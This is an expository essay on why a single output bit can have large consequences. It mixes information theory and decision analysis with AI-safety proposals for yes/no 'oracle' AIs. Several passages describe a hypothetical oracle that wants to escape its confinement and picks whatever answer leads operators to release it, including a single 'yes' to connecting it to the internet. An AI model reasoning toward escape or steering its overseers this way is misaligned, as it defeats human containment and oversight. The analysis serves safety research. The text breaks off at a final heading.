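# How a single output bit can have large effects: decisions, triggers and sensitive dynamics

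## What a bit measures, and why people try to limit an AI's output

In research on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that is only permitted to answer questions, so it affects the world only through the people or machines that act on its answers. The idea appealed to researchers who wanted useful work from a system whose aims they could not be sure of. Some of them also wanted to restrict the answers. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) list a proposal to let the oracle answer only "yes" or "no", along with physical containment, simulated environments and a reset after every question.

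The yes-or-no restriction is the extreme case of the idea that an AI can do very little if it can say very little. Whether that idea is right depends on what the length of a message limits.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) built the restriction into a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape its confinement. They model its choice as a small decision problem in which a human has just asked a question and the oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode. At least one, labelled *e*, eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the highest reward available. An intelligent oracle that can produce *e* will therefore produce it.

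The designers can take *e* off the list by estimating the length of the shortest message that could do damage and allowing only shorter ones. At the extreme, they ask a single question and allow only "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think it "highly unlikely" that either word would lead to the oracle's release. They conclude that the oracle is safe, provided that it maximizes only the reward for its next answer, since several harmless answers might be dangerous in combination.

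This is reasonable as a claim about escape, because talking a guard into opening the door takes an argument, a bribe or a threat, and one word is too short to convey any of them. Paul Christiano had made a similar case in 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, an essay about a hostile genie in a bottle. The owner learns from a filter on the bottle only whether the genie has solved a set problem. Since there are only two possible reports, the owner can decide beforehand how to respond to each. Christiano also saw that the timing had to be fixed, because a genie that could choose when to answer would have many more than two messages to send. His filter therefore accepts messages for ten minutes and reports at exactly the ten-minute mark. He later added a note that the scheme does not work, because he could not prove that a long series of genies, each answering one question, would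 have an incentive to answer honestly.

Escape is only one possible consequence of an answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, every output other than *e* leads to the same final state, so the model treats an answer that bankrupts its readers the same as one that changes nothing. In one of their examples, the oracle picks from a list the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Its owners act on the tip, and a week later they reward the oracle according to how the shares ranked. The model has no term for the money the owners may have at risk throughout that week. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that such a prediction can help to make itself true, but they treat this as a reason to choose questions carefully.

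Even the claim about release depends on what the operators ask. If they ask whether they can safely connect the machine to the internet, and plan to follow its answer, a single "yes" is enough to release it.

Later work has looked more closely at the person who reads the AI's output. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) traces a "boxing tradition" from the early oracle proposals through Armstrong and O'Rourke, and restates a worry present from the start, that people act on the answers they read, "so a persuasive oracle has an actuator after all". In Oberman's model, a person follows the AI's advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The AI is confined if that probability is zero, and in effect acts directly through the person if it is one. Some of Oberman's results require a channel that can recommend anything the person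 could do. When the person has only two options, a yes-or-no answer can recommend either.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

People state these limits in bits, a unit that comes from a 1948 paper by Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) reprints the paper. In an accompanying essay, *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Weaver (1949) warns that "information" has a special sense here. It concerns what a sender could say, so the chosen message has no amount of information on its own. In the simplest case, where the sender is equally free to choose any message, the amount is the base-2 logarithm of the number of messages available. Two messages make 1 bit, and sixteen make 4.

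The messages can be anything. In Weaver's example, 0 stands for the full text of the King James Bible and 1 stands for the word "Yes". The choice between them is one bit, and sending 0 is enough to deliver the whole Bible, provided the receiver already has a copy.

A bit, then, is one choice between two messages. The word also names a unit of information, equal to the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. The two uses come apart when the question is unbalanced, and entropy is the quantity that keeps track of this. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

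H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …),

which is the average surprise in learning which message came. For a fair coin both probabilities are ½ and H is exactly 1 bit. Now take an event with a probability of 0.1. News that it has happened carries log₂(1/0.1), about 3.32 bits. News that it has not happened carries only 0.15 bits, because that is what everyone expected. Weighted by how often each piece of news arrives, the average is 0.47 bits. The answer still takes up a full binary digit on the wire, but it removes less than half a bit of uncertainty.

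Entropy describes a message by itself, while mutual information measures how much the message reveals about something else. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes mutual information as the average number of bits that an output carries about an input. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty in the output Y minus the uncertainty about Y that remains once the input X is known. If a friend reports the toss of a fair coin but gets one toss in ten wrong, at random, the report has 1 bit of uncertainty before it arrives, the same as the coin. Someone who had seen the toss would still not know whether the report would be wrong, and that uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The report therefore carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If the friend never looked at the coin, the report carries no information about the toss, however confident the friend sounds. A single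 yes or no can carry at most 1 bit about anything.

### Why bit counts suit formal verification

Formal verification means proving, with steps that a machine can check, that a program has some property. Bit counts suit it well because the number of different outputs a program can produce is a property of the program. *NIFuzz* (2025), a paper on measuring leaks of secret data, gives the example of a program with four possible outputs that an observer could see, where one run can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Newsome and colleagues used the same kind of count to measure how much control an attacker has over a variable inside a program, taking the logarithm of the number of values the variable could have. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) adopts and tests this measure. Exact counting can be slow, and its tools sometimes fail even on trivial programs, so researchers also use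 approximate counters with known margins of error.

Metere applies the idea to language models that operate other software. A checker sits between the model and the software. It passes only the kinds of request on a declared list and turns everything else into a refusal. If the list has ten kinds of request, there are eleven possible results, so each request can convey at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits across this boundary. Eight requests in a row allow about 210 million possible sequences, few enough for a computer to go through them all. Metere treats the model as an adversary and does not try to verify it. The bound holds whatever the model is thinking, which is a major advantage when nobody can determine its aims from its internal workings.

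No comparable calculation exists for the effects of a request. How much harm deleting a file does depends on what was in it, who needed it and whether anyone kept a copy. These facts lie outside the program, so a proof about the program includes them only if someone adds them as assumptions.

### Howard's objection

Entropy and mutual information depend only on probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of rain at a picnic has the same entropy as a one-in-ten chance that a dam will burst.

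Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, criticized Shannon's measure of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). If losing all your assets in the stock market is exactly as probable as having whale steak for supper, he wrote, then news of either carries the same amount of information. He thought a theory that considers only the probabilities of outcomes, and not their consequences, could not describe "the importance of uncertainty to a decision maker", and that this explained why most attempts to use Shannon's theory outside communications had failed. In the paper's bidding problem, learning a rival's lowest bid is worth 27 times as much as learning one's own costs, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, a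 difference of one bit.

Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, quotes Howard with approval and adds that the engineers' measure grew out of the practical needs of the communications industry, and that Shannon at first tacitly assumed every transmission error had the same penalty. That is a sensible starting point for a telephone company, which does not know what its customers are discussing. Shannon later dropped the assumption and introduced a "fidelity criterion", which lets some errors matter more than others. Howard's complaint is therefore an objection to using the theory to measure importance, not to the theory as a theory of communication.

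Weaver distinguished three problems, which are getting symbols across accurately (the technical problem), conveying meaning, and affecting conduct in the desired way (what he called the effectiveness problem). Shannon's mathematics applies primarily to the technical problem, but Weaver insisted that limits found there carry over to the other two. He was right, because a receiver who can get only two signals cannot make three different responses depend on which one arrives. This limits the number of possible responses but not how large each one can be.

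Specialists in information leakage have also gone beyond counting bits. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022) measure a leak by how much it multiplies an adversary's expected gain from guessing a secret. This is closer to what people fear from a leak, but it doesn't measure the absolute size of the gain. A doubling could be from one dollar to two, or from one million dollars to two million.

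### One answer and two futures

Suppose a driver is taking medicine to a hospital that must have it by nightfall. At a fork in the road, she radios a dispatcher to ask whether to take the coast road. The dispatcher, who chooses the message, is the sender, and the driver, who acts on it, is the receiver. The stakes are the difference in value between the decision's possible outcomes, which here are that the medicine arrives in time or that it does not.

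Suppose first that both roads look equally good to everyone. The dispatcher says yes, the driver takes the coast road, and an hour later a boulder that nobody could have foreseen blocks the inland road. The realised difference is the distance between the future that follows from sending 0 and the one that follows from sending 1. Here it is as large as the stakes, because the hospital gets its medicine after one answer but not the other. The expected difference is the distance between the average outcomes after 0 and after 1, given what the sender knows at the time. Here it is zero, because the dispatcher had no reason to prefer either road, and even one who wanted to harm the hospital could have done no better than toss a coin.

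In a variation, the dispatcher knows that the bridge on the inland road is down and the driver does not. The two outcomes differ as much as before and the answer is just as short, but the dispatcher now knows which answer leads to which outcome. The steering gain is how much a sender's choice of message shifts the expected outcome, compared with picking the message by a fair coin flip. A coin flip would send the driver towards the broken bridge half the time, so a helpful dispatcher improves the expected outcome by half the stakes, and a hostile one can worsen it by the same amount.

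Let V₀ and V₁ be the values of what happens after a 0 and after a 1, and let E be the average over everything the sender does not know. The realised difference is |V₁ − V₀|, the expected difference is |E(V₁) − E(V₀)|, and the steering gain of a single yes or no is half the expected difference.

The dispatcher sent one bit on both occasions. The number of bits in a message measures how many futures the sender can choose between, two for one bit and at most 2ⁿ for *n* bits, not how much those futures differ. An inequality in Oberman's paper shows that, in a single round, advice can change the expected outcome, compared with giving no advice, by at most the probability that the person follows it multiplied by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. This limit does not depend on the length of the message. For a driver who always follows the dispatcher's advice, it equals the full gap between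 the best and worst outcomes.

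## How the stakes of a decision set the worth of a bit

The dispatcher's answer mattered because the two roads led to different results and the driver was going to follow it. The standard measure of such an answer in decision theory is the value of information, which is how well the receiver can expect to do by deciding after the message arrives, minus how well the receiver could have expected to do by deciding beforehand.

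### Calculating the value of a message

Suppose a riverside campsite has a one-in-ten chance of flooding tonight. The manager can evacuate or stay. Evacuating costs $2,000 whether or not the river rises. A flood that hits before anyone has moved costs $50,000.

| | Flood (probability 0.1) | No flood (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | lose 2 | lose 2 |
| Stay | lose 50 | lose 0 |

The table lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, and a payoff for each combination. Before any message arrives, staying has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and evacuating has a loss of 2, so the manager's best action is to evacuate.

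With a perfect one-bit forecast, the manager does best to evacuate after "flood", for a loss of 2, and to stay after "no flood", for a loss of 0. The forecast is "flood" one night in ten, so the expected loss falls from 2 to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The forecast is therefore worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8.

In general, let u(a, s) be the payoff of action a in state s, and let m be the message. Then

value of information = Σₘ P(m) · maxₐ E[u(a, s) | m] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

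The first term is the average result when the receiver picks the best action for each message, and the second is the average result when the receiver picks one action for all of them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies the same definition to people who work with an AI's predictions, and measures each signal against the best fixed action that someone without it could take. The value can never be negative for a receiver who uses the message optimally, because that receiver can always ignore it, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out.

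There is a shortcut to the same figure. If a message affects the world only through what the receiver does, it makes no difference on nights when the manager would have done the same thing anyway. Therefore

expected difference = probability that the bit changes the action × average difference in outcome when it does.

Without a forecast the manager evacuates, so only a forecast of "no flood" changes the action. That forecast comes with probability 0.9 and saves 2 each time, so the expected saving is again 1.8.

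The formula also works from the sender's side, comparing sending 1 with sending 0. Suppose the forecaster knows a flood is coming, and the manager follows forecasts half the time and otherwise ignores them. The two messages lead to different actions with probability 0.5, and the outcomes then differ by 48, so the expected difference is 24. The forecaster's steering gain is half of that, 12.

### Amount and value

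If the flood threatened a town instead of a campsite, and every cost in the table were 1,000 times larger, the best actions would stay the same and the forecast would be worth 1,800. The forecast would still carry 0.47 bits, because the chance of a flood would still be one in ten.

The economist Jacob Marschak returned to this contrast several times in the late 1960s. In *Efficient Choice of Information Services* (1968), he repeats Howard's point by comparing a forecast of rain with a forecast of financial ruin, each of which contains one bit. *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding* (1968), published from his lecture to the American Economic Association, gives an example in which the message with more bits is worth less. The style and colour of a bride's dress take two bits to report, and whether a stock will rise or fall takes one, but an investor with a fortune in the stock would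 rather hear about the stock.

Marschak thought that bits measure the cost of transmission. A gallon of whiskey is worth more than a gallon of gasoline, but moving either a mile costs about the same.

Of two sources of news about the same event, the one that carries more bits can also be worth less. In another example from the lecture, Marschak must decide whether to fly to an important appointment when there is a 10% chance of deadly weather. He can consult one of two barometers. The old one reads correctly 80% of the time in either kind of weather. The new one always reads high before good weather, but it also reads high half the time before deadly weather. By the formula for mutual information, the old barometer carries about 0.10 bits about the weather and the new one about 0.19. Yet Marschak calculates that he should keep the old one if death is more than seven times as bad as missing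 the appointment, because it misses fewer storms. He told his audience, "This is surely my case!" But if death is more than 37 times as bad, he should stay at home whatever either barometer reads, so both are worthless to him.

Amount and value agree when one source is a garbled copy of the other, meaning that someone could produce it by adding random errors to the original. The original then carries at least as many bits and is worth at least as much to every user. The mathematician David Blackwell proved that only this relation guarantees that one source is at least as good as another for everybody. Neither of the two barometers is a garbled copy of the other, so which is better depends on the stakes. Marschak concluded in 1969 that, in general, a source can transmit more information and still have a lower expected benefit.

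Calculating value takes more inputs than counting bits, and those inputs are harder to get. Marschak called assigning probabilities and payoffs a "headache", and *Information Systems in Management Science*, a journal article on how businesses evaluate information, describes applying the definition of value to real situations as extremely difficult, if not impossible. This is a good reason to count bits when nothing else can be counted, but the count is still not an estimate of value.

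### When a message is worth nothing

Suppose a flood at an unevacuated campsite would cost only 1. Evacuating costs 2, so the manager would not evacuate the campsite even if a flood were certain. A perfect forecast still carries 0.47 bits, but its value is zero because it would not change the manager's decision.

The forecast gains value as the damage from a flood rises from 2 to 20. When the damage is 10, the manager stays by default and a perfect forecast is worth 0.8. At 20, the manager is indifferent between staying and evacuating, and the forecast is worth 1.8. Above 20, its value stops rising, because a manager who faces a loss of 50 or 5,000 would evacuate without a forecast, and a true forecast can only save the cost of unnecessary evacuations. The worth of a bit therefore depends on how the receiver's action after the message differs from the one the receiver would have taken without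 it, and not on the size of the possible disaster alone.

A forecast can also be too unreliable to matter. Return to a flood cost of 50, and suppose that the forecast is right with probability *r*, whether or not a flood is coming. A manager who follows it has an expected loss of

0.2*r* + 6.8(1 − *r*).

Following the forecast has a lower expected cost than always evacuating, which costs 2, only if the probability *r* that the forecast is right is greater than 4.8/6.6, or about 0.73. If the forecast is right 70% of the time, the chance of a flood falls from 10% to about 4.5% after a "no flood" message. With these costs, evacuating is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 4%, so the manager evacuates after either message.

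Marschak worked out the general rule for two actions and a forecast of this kind. The rule multiplies the loss from choosing the wrong action in each state by the probability of that state. Here this gives 0.1 × 48 = 4.8 for a flood and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for no flood. The forecast has no value until its accuracy passes the larger figure divided by the sum of the two. Its value then rises in a straight line, and a perfect forecast is worth the smaller figure. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* extends this analysis to a receiver who keeps refining the information. In that case, the value rises in stretches and becomes steeper at each point where the action after some message changes.

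### Radner and Stiglitz on small amounts of information

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at the point where a message carries no information. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem and examines its conditions. The theorem concerns a message whose informativeness can vary, starting from zero, where the message is unrelated to the state of the world. It assumes that there are finitely many states and messages, and that the probabilities of the messages change smoothly as informativeness rises from zero. It also assumes that the receiver has a best response that changes continuously, starting from one action that is the same for every message.

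The first small amount of information is worth almost nothing. With no information, the receiver takes the same action whichever message arrives, so slightly changing how often each message arrives makes no difference. Adjusting the action slightly in response to the messages also gains almost nothing, because small changes around the best action barely affect the payoff. If more information is worth something, its value must rise faster at some point as the amount grows, so a buyer who pays a fixed price per unit of information will buy either none or a substantial amount.

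The campsite is an extreme case, since accuracy anywhere from 50% to 73% is worth nothing. In a less extreme example from Marschak, a farmer divides a field between a crop that does better in wet weather and one that does better in dry weather. Wet and dry seasons are equally likely. If a forecast is right with probability *p*, the best plan is to give a share *p* of the field to the crop suited to the predicted weather. This increases the harvest by (*p* − ½)²/2 compared with having no forecast. Any forecast better than a coin toss therefore increases the harvest, but one that is right 60% of the time brings only 4% of the gain from a perfect one.

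Without the theorem's conditions, even a tiny amount of information can have value. Chade and Schlee give an example of a receiver who starts out exactly undecided, so the slightest hint tips the choice. The campsite manager is in this position when a flood costs 20, so even a forecast that is right 51% of the time is worth something. In another of their examples, a message is rare but conclusive. Suppose the flood cost is 50 again, and on 1% of the nights without a flood the manager receives proof that no flood is coming, and otherwise hears nothing. This signal carries only about 0.0014 bits on average, but it is worth 0.018 because the proof saves an evacuation each time it arrives. The forecast that is right 70% of the time carries about thirty times as many bits but is worth nothing.

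Later work separated the properties of the message from those of the receiver. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the message alone that makes the marginal value zero whatever the receiver wants. When this condition fails, the first small amount of information has positive value for at least one possible receiver. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives separate conditions for receivers who, like the farmer, can adjust their actions gradually. For these receivers, the marginal value is zero if the average squared change in belief shrinks faster than the setting of the dial.

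Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on who chooses the information. He measures the amount of information by how far it moves the receiver's beliefs on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy. If someone picks the most useful information of a given amount for the decision at hand, the first small amount always has positive value, and returns never increase as the amount grows. The first small amount is almost always worthless if someone picks the least useful information instead. The rare proof and the 70% forecast fit this contrast. A limit on the number of bits still lets the sender choose what they are about, so a sender who knows the receiver's decision can make very few bits valuable.

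The farmer example also shows that the unit of measurement matters. A forecast that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.029 bits, so its gain per bit is 0.17, compared with 0.125 for a perfect forecast. The first small amounts of information are therefore worth the most per bit. Chade and Schlee prove that changing the unit of accuracy does not help a buyer who has to pay for every step of accuracy from the start, because the prices change with the unit. A buyer who pays by the bit, however, faces different prices and pays almost nothing for the first steps of accuracy.

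### Kelly's gambler

Bits and value do coincide in one well-known setting. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, describes a gambler with a private wire that brings him baseball results before anyone else knows them, while he can still bet at the original odds. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money, so each result carries exactly one bit. The gambler bets everything he has each time, so his money doubles with each bit, and after N results he has 2ᴺ times his starting capital.

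The match also holds for a wire that makes mistakes. If the wire is right with probability *q*, the gambler should bet a fraction 2*q* − 1 of his capital each time. The long-run growth of his capital, in doublings per bet, then equals the wire's information rate. A wire that is wrong one time in ten, like the friend who misreports coin tosses, carries 0.53 bits per result. The gambler should bet 80% of his capital on each game, and over a long series his money grows by a factor of about 1.44 per bet. Betting everything every time would give him a higher expected fortune, but he would almost certainly go broke eventually.

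Bits and doublings match because fair odds pay each outcome in inverse proportion to its probability. A fair bet on a one-in-ten event pays ten dollars for every dollar staked. News that the event has happened carries 3.32 bits and multiplies the stake by ten, which is 3.32 doublings. The cost of flood damage is not tied to the probability of a flood in this way. Kelly shows that the wire adds the same amount to the growth rate even when the odds are not fair, provided that the bookmaker takes no cut.

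The bits measure the rate of growth, however, and the gain in dollars still depends on the bankroll. Kelly remarks that the gambler's winnings "would depend only on how much he chose to bet". A perfect result earns $100 for a gambler with $100 and $1 million for one with $1 million. A gambler who starts with $1 gains $1 from his first perfect result and $512 from his tenth, because his bankroll has grown.

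The growth result also applies only to a gambler who can reinvest his winnings. Kelly considers another gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. A perfect wire earns him one dollar a week, however long he plays. A wire that is right 60% of the time earns him 20 cents a week on average, a fifth as much, while carrying about a thirty-fourth of the information.

Kelly accepted that the general way to value a communication system is to specify how bad each possible error would be, and that this normally depends on things outside the system. He set this approach aside because he thought it was too general to help explain communication in particular, but he did not claim that bits measure value in general.

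### When a trusted message is false

So far the receiver has known how reliable the message is. Now suppose someone has inverted the flood forecast and the manager still believes it is perfect. When a flood is coming, the manager receives "no flood", stays and loses 50. On every other night, the manager evacuates for nothing and loses 2. The expected loss is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8, compared with 2 for a manager who has no forecast. The inverted forecast therefore raises the expected loss by 4.8, while a true forecast would lower it by 1.8.

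The two effects do not grow together as the possible disaster gets worse. The figures below are for a manager who believes the forecast is perfect and chooses the best action given that belief.

| Loss from an unevacuated flood | Best action without a forecast | Gain from a true forecast | Harm from an inverted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | stay | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | evacuate | 1.8 | 4.8 |
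| 5,000 | evacuate | 1.8 | 499.8 |

When a flood would be catastrophic, a cautious manager evacuates even without a forecast. An accurate forecast then helps only by preventing unnecessary evacuations, but a false forecast of "no flood" stops an evacuation that is needed. The value of an accurate bit can therefore be a poor guide to the damage a false one could do in the same decision.

The inverted forecast carries 0.47 bits about the flood, the same as the true one. A manager who knows about the inversion does the opposite of what the forecast suggests and gets the full benefit. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (2025) makes the same assumption in a model where disinformation adds a constant bias to a noisy signal. A receiver who knows the size of the bias removes it, and the harm comes from not knowing it is there. In a simulation in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*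 (2021), one of two choices is correct, and a steady stream of disinformation favours the other strongly enough that decision makers who are unaware of it end up making the wrong choice.

The receiver is often unsure whether a forecast is honest. If the manager thinks the forecast is honest with probability *h* and inverted otherwise, the expected loss from following it is 0.2*h* + 6.8(1 − *h*). This is the same formula as for an unreliable forecast, so following the forecast makes sense only if *h* is above 0.73. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) suggests that where misinformation is common, taking information at face value may itself be irrational. But ignoring an honest forecast gives up the 1.8 it would have saved. If the manager follows the forecast only a fraction *t* of the time, an honest one saves 1.8*t* and an inverted one adds 4.8*t* to the loss, so both the benefit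 and the harm grow in proportion to trust.

A good record is not enough to justify trust. Someone who sends "no flood" every night is right 90% of the time but conveys no information, because the message never varies. A manager who trusts these messages stays every night and has an expected loss of 5, which is 3 more than with no forecast. The 73% threshold does not protect the manager, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in both states, and all of these errors occur on flood nights. Kelly's gambler risks even more, because if he believes his wire is perfect, he bets everything he has, and a single wrong result bankrupts him.

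Receivers can protect themselves by checking. In the model of *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a decision maker sees an AI's advice and can then pay for more information before acting. Suppose the campsite manager can pay 0.5 for a reading of the river that settles the question. Without a forecast, the manager buys the reading every night, and the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A true and trusted forecast now saves only 0.5, the price of the reading. If the manager trusts an inverted forecast enough to stop buying the reading, the expected loss rises from 0.7 to 6.8.

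## A bit that selects among prepared plans

A campsite manager already knows how to stay open for the night and how to evacuate everyone. A forecast of "flood" or "no flood" determines which of the two the manager does, without containing instructions for either. Staying open and evacuating are both prepared plans, meaning courses of action that the receiver already has and will carry out when a particular message arrives.

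### Messages as indexes

Suppose a town has two flood plans, each a million words long. At six characters a word and eight bits a character, sending either plan would take about 48 million bits. Choosing between them takes one bit, however long they are. The bit works as an index, like a page number, so the receiver must already have the text, as with the Bible in Weaver's example. Twenty bits are enough to pick out any one of about a million plans.

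The same message can give different receivers different amounts of information. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, imagines two soldiers held prisoner in different countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoner choose between "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". The other allows only "I am well", so there it means only "I am alive". Either man could also have sent nothing. If every possibility was equally likely, the first wife has received two bits and the second one bit.

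In another of Ashby's examples, a woman visits her husband in prison and wants him to know whether the police have caught a confederate. The warder forbids messages, so she asks to send in a cup of coffee. Before the arrest, the couple may have agreed on a code in which sugar means one thing and no sugar another. The warder can't find such a message by inspecting the cup, because the meaning of the sugar is in the prisoner's memory. He can only make sure that just one kind of cup can arrive, so he sweetens the coffee heavily, tells the prisoner he has done so, and takes away the spoon in case that is the signal.

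### Revere's lanterns

The best-known one-bit code is probably "one, if by land, and two, if by sea", from Henry Wadsworth Longfellow's 1860 poem about Paul Revere. On the night of 18 April 1775, lanterns in a church steeple signalled which route British troops had taken from Boston into the Massachusetts countryside. The fighting at Lexington the next morning began the American Revolutionary War.

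The lantern code was real, but Longfellow's poem changes its purpose. The poem has Revere watching for the lanterns from the far bank of the river, and Paul Revere House (2016) lists their purpose as one of its two significant departures from fact. *A Letter from Col. Paul Revere to the Corresponding Secretary* explains that Revere had agreed on the signal two days earlier with a Colonel Conant and others in Charlestown, across the river from Boston, because he and his friends were afraid that no messenger would be able to leave the city. Revere already knew that the troops were moving when he asked a friend to show the lanterns. Two other friends then rowed him across to Charlestown, where Conant's group told him that they had seen the signal. The sexton, Robert Newman, and Captain John Pulling had carried the two lanterns up the tower, where they hung for less than a minute, according to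 the American Battlefield Trust's *Old North Church*.

If a watcher already knew that the troops would march that night, the number of lanterns carried one bit; otherwise there were three possible signals, because the steeple could also stay dark. Either way, a minute of light could convey "the troops are leaving by boat" only because the people at both ends had agreed on the code. The signal did not include the route to Lexington or the names of people to wake.

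The size of the effect is harder to judge than the legend suggests. The difference between one lantern and two mattered only if the Charlestown men would have acted differently, and Revere mentions no separate plan for each number in his letter. Seeing any lantern may have mattered more, as a signal to start. The lanterns were also a backup. Joseph Warren, the patriot leader who sent Revere out, had already sent William Dawes by the land route, and both riders reached Lexington that night. If British patrols had stopped both, the lanterns might have been the only warning. A patrol captured Revere later that night on the road to Concord.

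### The pointsman

Victorian writers also used the railway pointsman, who worked the levers that moved the rails at a junction, as an image for a small act with a large result. *The Pointsman* (Stanley, 2008), a history of how the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the image, reports that a pointsman in 1880 might pull two thousand levers in a twelve-hour shift.

Maxwell was a devout Christian who wanted to know how a soul could guide a body without supplying any of its energy. In an 1862 letter to his friend Lewis Campbell, he compared the soul to a pointsman, who directs a train although "it is the rails that bear the thrust". In an 1870 letter about heat, he imagined a being that lets fast molecules through a small door and keeps slow ones back, so that one vessel of gas grows hotter and another colder without any work. He likened this being, now known as Maxwell's demon, to a pointsman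 who sends the express along one line and the goods train along another.

A 300-tonne train moving at 60 kilometres an hour has about 42 million joules of kinetic energy. A pointsman who diverts it by pulling a lever through one metre with a force of 200 newtons uses only 200 joules. He isn't pushing the train, so his strength doesn't limit how much energy he can redirect.

He has other limits. As Stanley puts it, he can deflect the train only at certain times and under certain circumstances. He also can't send it to a town that has no track. Ten junctions in a row let him choose among up to 1,024 destinations, but only if someone has already laid a line to each.

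### Who did the selecting

It seems odd to credit the pointsman with bringing a train to Edinburgh when surveyors, builders and a driver did nearly everything. One way to divide the credit is to measure how far each of them narrowed the possibilities. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes such a measure for optimizers, meaning anything that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. The method counts the outcomes that the optimizer ranks at least as high as the one it reached, and divides by the number of possible outcomes. Reaching the best thousandth of the possibilities takes about 10 bits of optimization.

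Suppose there were about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible flood plans, and the town's planners reduced them to the two in the safe. They did 39 bits of narrowing and left one bit for whoever sends the final message. These counts fairly describe how the work was divided, but they don't measure the consequences of each choice. If one plan saves the town and the other floods it, the last bit decides which happens.

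John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, asked a related question about how many bits of optimization a system can gain by observing one more bit about its surroundings. In his setup, the system receives a random goal, makes its observation and then acts. He measures optimization by how many bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. He conjectured that observing *N* more bits can add at most *N* bits of optimization.

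In the simplest case, observing one bit adds one bit of optimization. Suppose a lamp lights only when its two switches are in different positions, and one switch is set at random. A person who controls the other switch can choose whether the lamp is on if they can see the random one, but otherwise the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever they do.

Wentworth then found that the conjecture is false. A counterexample is a channel that can carry a million bits but is protected by a random 50-bit password. The sender submits a message with a guess at the password, and if the guess is wrong, only zeros come out at the other end. A sender who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of getting through, so on average about a billionth of a bit arrives. A sender who knows it gets all million bits through, so observing 50 bits adds about a million bits to what the sender can transmit.

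Almost all of the gain comes from the last few digits. With 49 digits of the password, the sender guesses the last one correctly half the time and can expect to deliver about half a million bits. The fiftieth digit adds the other half million. Wentworth took the example to suggest that each observed bit can roughly double the amount of optimization. Doubling doesn't describe every case, though, since in the lamp example the amount goes from zero to one.

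In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) agrees that there is no upper limit and asks what else the sender needs. A bank password works this way, but only for someone who knows what a bank is and how its login page behaves. In dr s's toy world, where simple instructions move bits around a tape, listing every instruction in a lock takes more bits than the lock releases. A lock with a regular pattern has a much shorter description, just as a few laws of physics cover many cases. Even so, a small amount of knowledge can have this effect only if the world already contains the lock.

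The password example is consistent with a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, although the two appear to conflict. As *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains, the theorem concerns a controller that tries to make a system more predictable by lowering its entropy. A controller that can see the system can beat the largest reduction available to any "blind" controller, whose actions carry no information about the system, by at most the number of bits its own action carries about the starting state. The password example fits within this limit because the blind controller may have any starting conditions, including a lock whose password is certain in advance.

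The theorem also limits the total effect of the bits, not the effect of each one. In a game from the same essay, a computer picks a random five-bit string. A player who matches it turns it into 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. With no information, the best player leaves 4.94 bits of entropy in the result. Seeing one bit of the string lowers this only to 4.85, and seeing four lowers it to 2.83. Seeing the fifth removes the remaining 2.83.

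A commenter on dr s's post objected to this way of counting, using the example of a button that opens many doors at once. The button's designer had already reduced all the possible arrangements of doors to two, so the designer did most of the optimization and whoever presses the button contributes one bit. As dr s replied, the password holder is in a different position, with a million separate switches to set once the lock is open.

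The button is the better model of an oracle that answers only yes or no. The password example is about how much a system observes, and its sender still writes a million-bit message. Whatever the oracle has observed, its goal can affect the outcome only through its yes-or-no answer, so by Wentworth's measure it can exert at most one bit of optimization. The people who decided what "yes" and "no" would lead to did the rest of the selecting.

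### The choice between two databases

In 2024, Simon Fischer proposed a way to get useful answers from a powerful, untrusted optimizer. The discussion that followed focused on the effects a one-bit choice can have.

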